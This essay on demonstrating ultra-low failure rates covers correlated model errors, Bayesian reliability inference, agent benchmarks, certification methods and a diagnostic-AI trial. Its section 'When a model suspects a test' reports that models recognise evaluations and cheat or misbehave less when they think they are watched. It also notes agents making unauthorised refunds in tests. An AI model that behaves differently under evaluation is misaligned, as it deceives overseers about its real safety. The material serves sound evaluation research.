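Engineers reach very low failure rates in hardware by combining parts that fail independently. The software equivalent is to have several teams each write a version of the same program, then use the majority output. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails only if at least two are wrong together. If their failures are independent, the system fails on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs. At one input a second, this is about one failure in 100 million hours.

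Without assuming that the versions fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate that the system's chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. To find out where in that range the system falls, testers would have to measure how often two versions fail together. If the system's chance of failure must be no more than one in a billion per hour, joint failures must be at least that rare, so measuring them would take as long as testing the whole system.

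A long test can be misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the testers observe no joint failure in 100 years. They may conclude that the versions are independent and that joint failures occur about three times in 10 billion hours. But if joint failures really happened once in 10 million hours, the testers would still have about a 92% chance of seeing none in 100 years.

In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 versions of a program a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of them, and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data, in which a vote among three versions was still five to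 nine times more reliable than a single version. This is a useful gain, but much smaller than independent failures would have given. The teams that wrote the versions had also all worked from the same requirements, so voting could not have protected against a mistake in those.

### AI models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies are a modern version of this experiment, because developers often use one model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A model used to grade others overrated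 those less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes that it would also have made.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to show how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the probability is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

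They asked 15 models to judge true and false claims and found a correlation of about 0.25 between the models' written answers on false claims. The effect of such a correlation is modest when errors are common and very large when they are rare:

| Error rate of each model | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, with a correlation of 0.25 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.3% | 3 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.26% | 26 |
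| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.025% | 250 |

With a correlation of 0.25, the second model would miss at least a quarter of the first one's errors, however accurate both became. Nobody knows whether the correlation stays at 0.25 when errors are very rare, and measuring it would require the long tests that adding a second model was meant to avoid. In one comparison based on the models' internal activity, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

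Estimates based on pairs of models can also understate how often larger groups fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have solved those. A statistical model based on pairs predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction.

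Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and people disagreed a lot on a third of the questions, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement among models as proof that an answer is correct.

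### A failure rate needs a confidence level

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject two decades after drafting their original paper. They now put more emphasis on stating every claim as a pair, a failure rate and the confidence that the evidence gives in it. The same 3,000 failure-free trials support many such pairs:

| Claimed failure rate | Confidence from 3,000 failure-free trials |
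|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| Below 1 in 2,000 | 78% |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 3% |

A company that advertises "fewer than one failure in 10,000" after this test may be right, but it has very little evidence for the claim. A regulator who sets a failure rate without a confidence level therefore lets the developer decide how much evidence is enough. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, their 275 million miles would fall to about 64 million.

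Other writers had cited Littlewood and Strigini as saying that nobody could demonstrate a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or 100,000 per demand. The two replied that they had never set such a limit, and that what can be shown depends on the system and the available evidence. By 2011, computers were fast enough to run very long tests in simulation, which left doubts about the quality of the tests rather than their number. A simulator may leave out something important, and the program that checks the answers may be faulty. If there is a 5% chance that a driving simulator misrepresents heavy rain badly enough to hide a dangerous fault, running a billion more simulated miles would not reduce that chance.

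Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect reject any use of probabilities for design faults. These engineers think that asking for such probabilities encourages self-deception, and they prefer better development practices. Littlewood and Strigini answer that nobody can decide which practices are better without asking how often the resulting systems cause accidents, which is a question about probability.

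### What earlier evidence adds

Test results are rarely the only evidence about a system. Engineers may also know how it was built and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics combines prior beliefs based on this knowledge with the test results to give a probability that the system is good enough.

Littlewood and Strigini first considered an assessor with almost no prior opinion. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

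*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion. An assessor who concludes after a test of only 1,000 hours that the system has an even chance of lasting a million must have believed something close to that before the test. In the paper's example, she must already give the system about a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raises this only to 50%.

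A good track record gives only limited confidence in a new product. If a company's last eight products all met their target, an assessor who started with no opinion about its methods should give the next one a 9/10 chance of doing the same. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and engineers have no accepted way to measure similarity between programs.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a more cautious method for assessors who can justify some prior beliefs but not a complete set. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the calculation then uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with them. The method goes back to work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which starts from the premise that safety claims are rarely certain.

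In a simple version, she has a confidence *θ* that the system has practically no chance of failing. The worst case is that, if she is wrong, its failure rate is only just above the limit *b*, because such a system is the bad one most likely to pass the test. After *n* trials without a failure, her confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*bn*))

For a limit of one failure in 1,000, she needs the following number of clean trials to reach 95%:

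| Prior confidence that failure is practically impossible | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,940 |
| 80% | 1,560 |
| 90% | 750 |
| 95% | None |

With a prior confidence of 90%, the same formula requires about 69 million miles without a death to demonstrate the human death rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares this with the 275 million miles required by classical statistics. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief. If the evidence justified a prior confidence of only 50%, the assessor's confidence after 750 trials without a failure should be 68%, not 95%.

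The advantage can also reverse once failures occur. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers a fleet that has had 43 deaths, about the number expected in 5 billion miles at a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. Under the beliefs the paper assumes, the conservative method then requires 10 to 20 times more miles than the other methods.

It is difficult to justify a strong prior belief that a neural network is nearly perfect. Engineers can argue for such a belief about a short program that has been mathematically proven correct, but they have no comparable argument for a learned model, and the developer's earlier models all made mistakes.

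### Widening use in stages

New aircraft enter service without enough test flights to predict a lifetime of safe operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives a reason this can be acceptable. Test flights might number about 1,000, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million flights. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

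Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini have applied this idea to driverless cars under the name "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how a developer uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the probability of operating without failure for a limited period. The developer expands the fleet only as far as this bound allows, and safe operation then provides evidence for a longer or larger next stage.

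Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why small stages matter. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a death, and the assessor had no prior opinion. The chance of a death in the next stage is about 9% if that stage is 1 million miles, and about 91% if it is 100 million.

But dividing the same mileage into stages does not by itself reduce the total risk. Over all the stages from 10 million to 110 million miles, the chance of at least one death is still 91%. Stages do let the developer stop or make changes after the first death, before the fleet grows further. This makes gradual expansion a good policy for faults that cause one accident at a time. Like staged updates, it does little against a dormant fault in every copy, or against a first failure so severe that nobody can recover from it.

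### The assumptions that AI breaks

These calculations assume that the system stays the same, so a developer who changes the software during a test normally has to start counting again. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires evidence from the same version and some road testing of each new one. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week needs more than two and a half years to collect 275 million miles, and its developer will probably replace the software many times before then. Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) quotes Strigini, who defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that it assumes an unchanging car used in an unchanging way.

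Evidence from before a change can still be useful afterward. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a car moved to a new setting that its assessors have good reason to consider no more dangerous than the old one. After 200 scenarios there without a failure, they can be 84% confident that the car meets a limit of one failure in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to about 90%. Further evidence from the old setting adds very little, because the remaining doubt is about the prior beliefs and whether the two settings are comparable.

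The test inputs must also resemble those the system will meet in use. Suppose a car fails once in a million miles by day and once in 10,000 miles at night. If 1% of the test miles are at night, it fails about twice per million miles. If customers then do 20% of their driving at night, the rate rises to about 21 per million, although the car has not changed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) tries to prevent this by fitting each test scenario to data on human driving, then certifying a car that passes every case. This is sensible, but people may behave differently around a driverless car, which data on human driving would not show.

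Similar trials also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If 3,000 scans consist of ten nearly identical images from each of 300 patients, the sample is closer to 300 independent trials, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to correlated trials by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

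Finally, the testers must be able to recognise a failure. A crash is obvious, but a wrong legal citation or a subtly bad diagnosis may not be. If the checker catches only half of all failures, a clean run of *n* trials supports a limit of 6/*n*, not 3/*n*. If a person needs one minute to check each answer, checking 3 million answers takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion would take 25,000 years. Developers therefore have a strong reason to use another AI model as the checker, but that model will tend to miss errors it would also make.

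Gorbett and colleagues describe a method that finds some of the errors two models share, without needing the right answers. They give both models a pair of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those look the same as cases where both models are right. In their illustration, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and the method finds 6 of these.

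### Requirements that nobody can verify

These results are the main practical objection to near-zero thresholds. If no feasible test can distinguish a system that fails once in a billion hours from one that fails once in ten million, the threshold cannot help anyone choose between them. A regulator has to reject both or rely on other evidence. For software, aviation relies on development methods, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that this meant demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Requirements can also tighten faster than verification improves. By 2011 the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B.

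A requirement may be right even if nobody can show that a system meets it. The tolerable rate of a disaster depends on how much harm it would do, and expensive testing doesn't reduce that harm. Suppose a society would accept a certain catastrophe no more than once in a million years. After ten years without one, it can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.3 a year, and that limit is 300,000 times the rate it would accept. Being unable to show that the rate is low enough is a good reason not to deploy a system that could plausibly cause the catastrophe, unless something else prevents it.

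Littlewood and Strigini accept that refusing to deploy a system may be the right decision. They also accept that a regulator may openly set a weaker requirement, at least for the system's early life. They see this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by overstating the technical evidence. A weaker requirement is most reasonable where the existing method already does a lot of harm, as human driving does, and where the first failures would be small enough to learn from.

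A developer can also design the surrounding equipment so that the software can be less reliable. Draft British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, which is feasible for many systems. The rest of the protection has to come from equipment that does not share the software's faults.

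## Tests of how reliably AI models behave

Current AI models fail often enough for researchers to study their failures in a few hundred trials. Tests of that size are too small to show that a model meets a strict error limit. By the 3/*n* rule, even 500 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 170. But these tests do show whether a model repeats its mistakes and whether the mistakes were predictable. Some researchers have proposed ways to estimate much lower failure rates from small samples.

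### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model acted as an agent on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

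They divided reliability into four dimensions, which they measured with twelve scores:

| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Low in all models, which often failed on tasks they had solved in another run |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording hurt some much more than others |
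| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | Stated confidence matches the success rate better in recent models |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules, such as unauthorised changes | Recent models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common violation |

An overall score that averages the first three dimensions rose only slightly over the 24 months, although the models became much more accurate. The score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

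The way Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency may explain part of this result. For each task they calculated (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, one that it solves four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that it solves three times out of five scores 0.04. But a task that it always fails also scores 1, because they wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy. A new model that starts to solve a task half the time, when its predecessor never solved it, is therefore more useful but gets a lower consistency score. This may be one reason why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

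Predictability matters most to an operator who can send doubtful cases to a person. Suppose an agent fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks. If it reports 90% confidence every time, its confidence matches its success rate but is useless for choosing which tasks to check. A person who checked 100 tasks at random would find about 10 of the failures. If the agent always reported its lowest confidence on the tasks it failed, a person who checked the 100 lowest-confidence tasks would find all the failures. Agents' confidence scores have generally become better at separating failures from successes on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where they got worse in some of the newest models.

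Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from an agent that acts without review, such as one that issues refunds, than from a coding assistant whose work a programmer reads first. Their evidence is fairly narrow, since they used two sets of tasks and one way of connecting the models to tools for each.

### Simple questions asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total.

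The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86% of groups. Some of the individual results were:

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if every try were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
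| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every try. The models did much better than those figures because their failures cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of single tries and would be wrong on all four tries for 2.1% of questions, so asking again hardly helped.

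Although many failures repeat, they are hard to predict. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on just one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who finds one failure therefore learns little about which similar questions the model will get wrong. But different models tend to fail on the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three questions in the group produced only 11 failures in total, and the researchers had found nothing ambiguous about the difficult one when they checked it.

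These figures overstate how often the models fail on ordinary simple questions, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of a panel of mostly older models had got it wrong. They also discarded any group of questions if fewer than three of four people could solve the original. People answered 90.8% of the remaining original questions correctly, so the best models beat them on a single try even though the selection favoured people. Nobody measured how consistently one person would answer the variants, so the stricter score has no human benchmark.

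People did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models did the reverse. Kelly and colleagues attribute about 73% of the models' wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, the share of groups with 16 correct answers rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

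The score also depends on what counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, and counting those refusals as failures lowered its 16-answer score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Counting them is reasonable here because the questions were harmless, but a hospital might prefer a refusal to a wrong dose.

Scores on this test have risen quickly. Claude Fable went from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. This is compatible with the small gains that Rabanser and colleagues found, because a model can raise its score on this test just by learning to answer more questions. The Google score is more relevant for setting an error limit, since a wrong answer can do harm whether or not the model repeats it. The consistency score is more useful for deciding how to catch the remaining errors.

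### A two-stage test for regulators

To decide whether a system passes a test, a regulator needs a maximum acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, note that laws such as the EU AI Act require safety without setting one, and they propose a two-stage procedure to fill the gap. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. For a car's emergency brakes, the range might be pictures of pedestrians with up to a certain amount of glare. Then a tester samples the system's behaviour within that range and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

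Separating the stages prevents developers from quietly choosing a limit that their product happens to meet, and it lets the public debate the limit before anyone tests the product. The tester needs only the network's outputs, so a regulator could repeat the test after every update without seeing how the network works inside.

The second stage uses a method called RoMA, which Levy and a colleague published in 2021. For a program that labels images, it works like this:

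1. The tester takes a picture that the network labels correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example by adding random noise.
2. For each copy, the network gives a confidence for every possible label. The tester records the highest confidence in a wrong label.
3. The tester checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, a mathematical transformation may make them fit.
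4. From the fitted curve, the tester calculates the probability that the confidence in a wrong label will cross the threshold for a misclassification.
5. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many pictures of the same kind and averages the results. A formula called Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far that average is likely to be from the true one.

The fourth step lets the tester estimate failure rates too low to observe. Suppose the highest wrong confidence averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a misclassification requires 0.50, which is six standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, only about one value in a billion is that high. A tester could calculate this from 1,000 copies without seeing a misclassification.

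Levy and Perl cite evidence that RoMA is accurate at higher failure rates. On small networks of about 300 artificial neurons, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%. The exact method took hours, while RoMA took under 16 minutes. In a test on text with typing errors, RoMA estimated that a language model would give stable results 94.44% of the time, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. That difference of 0.17 percentage points would hardly matter if the failure rate limit were 1 in 20, but it is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion.

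### Why the braking example falls short

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an emergency braking system and adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They divide the limit among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The example, which they call a proof of concept, includes no sample size, measured failure rate or certified product.

The required sample size is a serious obstacle. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

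*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²)

pictures for a margin of error *t*. If *t* is 10⁻⁹, the tester needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take some 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. The inequality is so demanding because it allows for any pattern of values between 0 and 1 and takes no advantage of failures being rare. Simply counting failures is far more efficient if none occur:

| Pictures tested | Margin from Hoeffding's inequality | Limit shown by a direct test with no failures |
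|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 660 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 4.6 billion | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in a billion |

Even the direct test needs 4.6 billion independent pictures with known correct labels. Altered copies of one picture do not count as independent.

The estimate for each picture also depends on the bell curve holding six standard deviations from the average, where the tester has no data. Suppose one alteration in 10,000 hides a pedestrian's outline and completely changes the network's response. A sample of 1,000 altered copies has a 90% chance of including no such alteration. The recorded values could then pass the check for a normal distribution, and the tester would calculate a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is 100,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and falsely certify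 an unsafe system.

The units also differ, because the limit is per hour and the method measures failures per altered picture. If a camera took 10 pictures a second and each misread picture independently caused a failure to brake, the limit would have to be about 3 failures per 100 trillion pictures. A real braking system would probably combine several pictures, so one misreading would matter less, but the tester would have to measure how much less.

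RoMA also starts only from pictures that the network labels correctly. If the network misses one pedestrian in 100 in clear, unaltered pictures, the calculation leaves out those misses. The certificate does not cover inputs outside the chosen range, so a range defined by glare, scratches and noise could leave out a pedestrian lying in the road. It also does not cover deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that triggers a safe fallback when conditions leave the certified range, but detectors for unfamiliar inputs also miss some of them, as discussed in the first section.

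Repeated testing raises the chance that a system that should fail will eventually pass. Levy and Perl expect developers to retrain a system that fails and test it again. At 99% confidence, each version that should fail has up to a 1% chance of passing. If a developer submits 50 such versions, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 40%. The authority would need to count the attempts and require stronger evidence after each failure.

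The proposal is much more convincing for a limit such as one failure in 1,000. A direct test would need only about 4,600 independent trials without a failure, and a tester could compare the fitted curve with observed failures.

### Forecasting failures that have not appeared

Developers typically test language models on hundreds or thousands of requests, but the models answer billions once in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict failures at that larger scale by measuring how close a model comes to failing in a small test (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). A language model chooses its words partly at random, so even a request that it nearly always refuses has some probability of producing a harmful answer. The researchers can often calculate the probability of a particular answer without waiting for the model to give it.

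They then looked at how this probability rises for the riskiest request as the number of requests grows. If *p* is that probability, they assume that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. In a made-up case where the factor is two-thirds, the pattern looks like this:

| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
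| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests would probably see no harmful answer, but could forecast the other rows from the first two. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the curve to the ten riskiest requests in each test.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and checked the forecasts against much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts were badly wrong. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

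Most of these forecasts were about the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for keywords that indicated useful instructions. Their predictions of whether the riskiest request would succeed on more than half of its tries were correct 75% of the time.

A forecast for the riskiest request can also miss danger spread across many requests. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is almost certain. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk separately. Their forecasts starting from 1,000 requests were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

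Like RoMA, this method extends a curve beyond the data, but the paper also measured how often the resulting forecasts were wrong. It tested the method only up to a few hundred thousand requests, on models that newer ones have since replaced. It also drew the small and large samples from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when one approach fails. A forecast above the error limit is a good reason to delay a release, but one below it is a weaker reason to go ahead, because about a third of the forecasts were too low even under these favourable conditions.

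### When a model suspects a test

A measured failure rate is useful only if the model behaves in a test as it does in use. Models' written reasoning increasingly includes remarks that a situation looks like a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate of such remarks at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some later experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested and fell when they added it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

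*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous blogger peralice (2026), reports a small experiment in which models had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while version 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds, a test that a model can recognise as a test could produce a cheating rate about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and running more trials would make that figure more precise without correcting it.

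A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it would in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was true and in the other if it was false. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A regulator therefore cannot correct for test awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, because the error can go in either direction.

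One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes taking conversations with a recent model, removing identifying details and having a new model respond in the same situations. The new model then has less reason to suspect that it is being tested, and the mix of requests is realistic. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures or failure rates, because people now use AI differently. Even recent conversations cannot include uses that people will attempt only once a more capable model is available.

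Researchers usually detect test awareness by reading a model's reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, based on its pre-release tests, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Hobbhahn warns that attempts to remove test awareness may only make it less visible. If a new model's reasoning mentions tests less often than the previous model's did, the developer cannot easily tell whether test awareness has declined or is only written down less often.

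## How clinical trials set error limits for diagnostic AI

Researchers testing diagnostic software usually set a pass mark before anyone sees the results. They can do this without knowing how the software works, as with the drugs of unknown mechanism discussed earlier. How well the pass mark reflects a tolerance for harm depends on how they chose it.

### IDx-DR and its pass marks

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that causes more than 24,000 Americans a year to lose some of their sight. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than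 mild disease and should see a specialist.

The trial set a separate limit for each kind of error. It required 85% sensitivity, which is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and 82.5% specificity, which is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. These thresholds allow 15 missed cases per 100 people with the disease and 17.5 false alarms per 100 people without it.

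*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the software on 900 people with diabetes at 10 clinics. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers decided by majority who had the disease. IDx, the software's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

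| | Rate the trial had to rule out | Pass mark | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The statistical test was less strict than the pass marks, because it only required evidence that sensitivity was at least 75%. A system that found about 82% of cases would have met that requirement. IDx-DR's estimated sensitivity was above 85%, but the lower end of its confidence interval was about 82%, so the trial demonstrated a miss rate of at most about 18%, not 15%. If the FDA had required confidence that the true sensitivity was above 85%, IDx-DR would have failed on sensitivity, though its specificity would still have passed.

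### How the researchers justified the marks

According to Abràmoff and colleagues, the thresholds reflected the number of patients they expected to enrol and the regulator's requirements. Neither reason is an estimate of how much sight patients would lose if the system missed 15% of cases. Enrolment matters because smaller differences take more patients to detect. The researchers needed 149 people with the disease to distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 75%, and would have needed roughly four times as many to distinguish 85% from 80%.

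The human benchmark gives the marks some support. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes in the usual way found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that the same grading standard identifies. But they examined different patients, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

The FDA explained in its decision (reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*) that it could accept some misses because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a case that the first one missed. A false alarm leads to a specialist examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

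If the software misses a patient's disease today, it would probably miss it again tomorrow. In a smaller study in the same file, operators ran the whole procedure ten times on each of 24 patients, and 23 got the same result every time. Later screenings help mainly because the disease becomes easier to see as it gets worse. In the main trial, IDx-DR flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form, but it missed 4 of the 51 who had sight-threatening disease on the broadest definition.

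Another company's software for the same task, which the FDA cleared in 2022, had different thresholds. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists a required sensitivity above 82% and specificity above 87%. A program with 84% sensitivity and 90% specificity would meet these thresholds but not IDx-DR's. The thresholds are therefore better understood as terms each company settled with the regulator than as a general medical limit on missed retinopathy.

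### The same software can have several error rates

IDx-DR found 87% of cases in the clinics, whereas an almost identical version had found 97% in a laboratory data set. The miss rate was therefore about four times as high in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to less skilled photographers, a more demanding reference standard and a less selective choice of patients. The same pass mark can therefore be much easier to meet on stored images than in a clinic.

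The choice of reference standard alone can greatly change a system's measured sensitivity. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for retinopathy, reports that IDx-DR's sensitivity among Dutch patients was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. The higher figure would have met the FDA's threshold, but the lower one would have fallen well short.

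Unusable pictures also affect measured accuracy. The main analysis of the FDA trial leaves out 33 patients whom the software could not assess, 10 of whom had the disease. Counting those 10 as missed would lower the observed sensitivity from 87% to 83%. But the FDA's instructions call for an immediate retest or referral when the software gives no result. If all 33 were referred to a specialist, sensitivity would be 88% and specificity would fall from about 90% to 86%. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that sensitivity and specificity both fell when it included patients with missing or unusable pictures.

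### How much worse a new method may be

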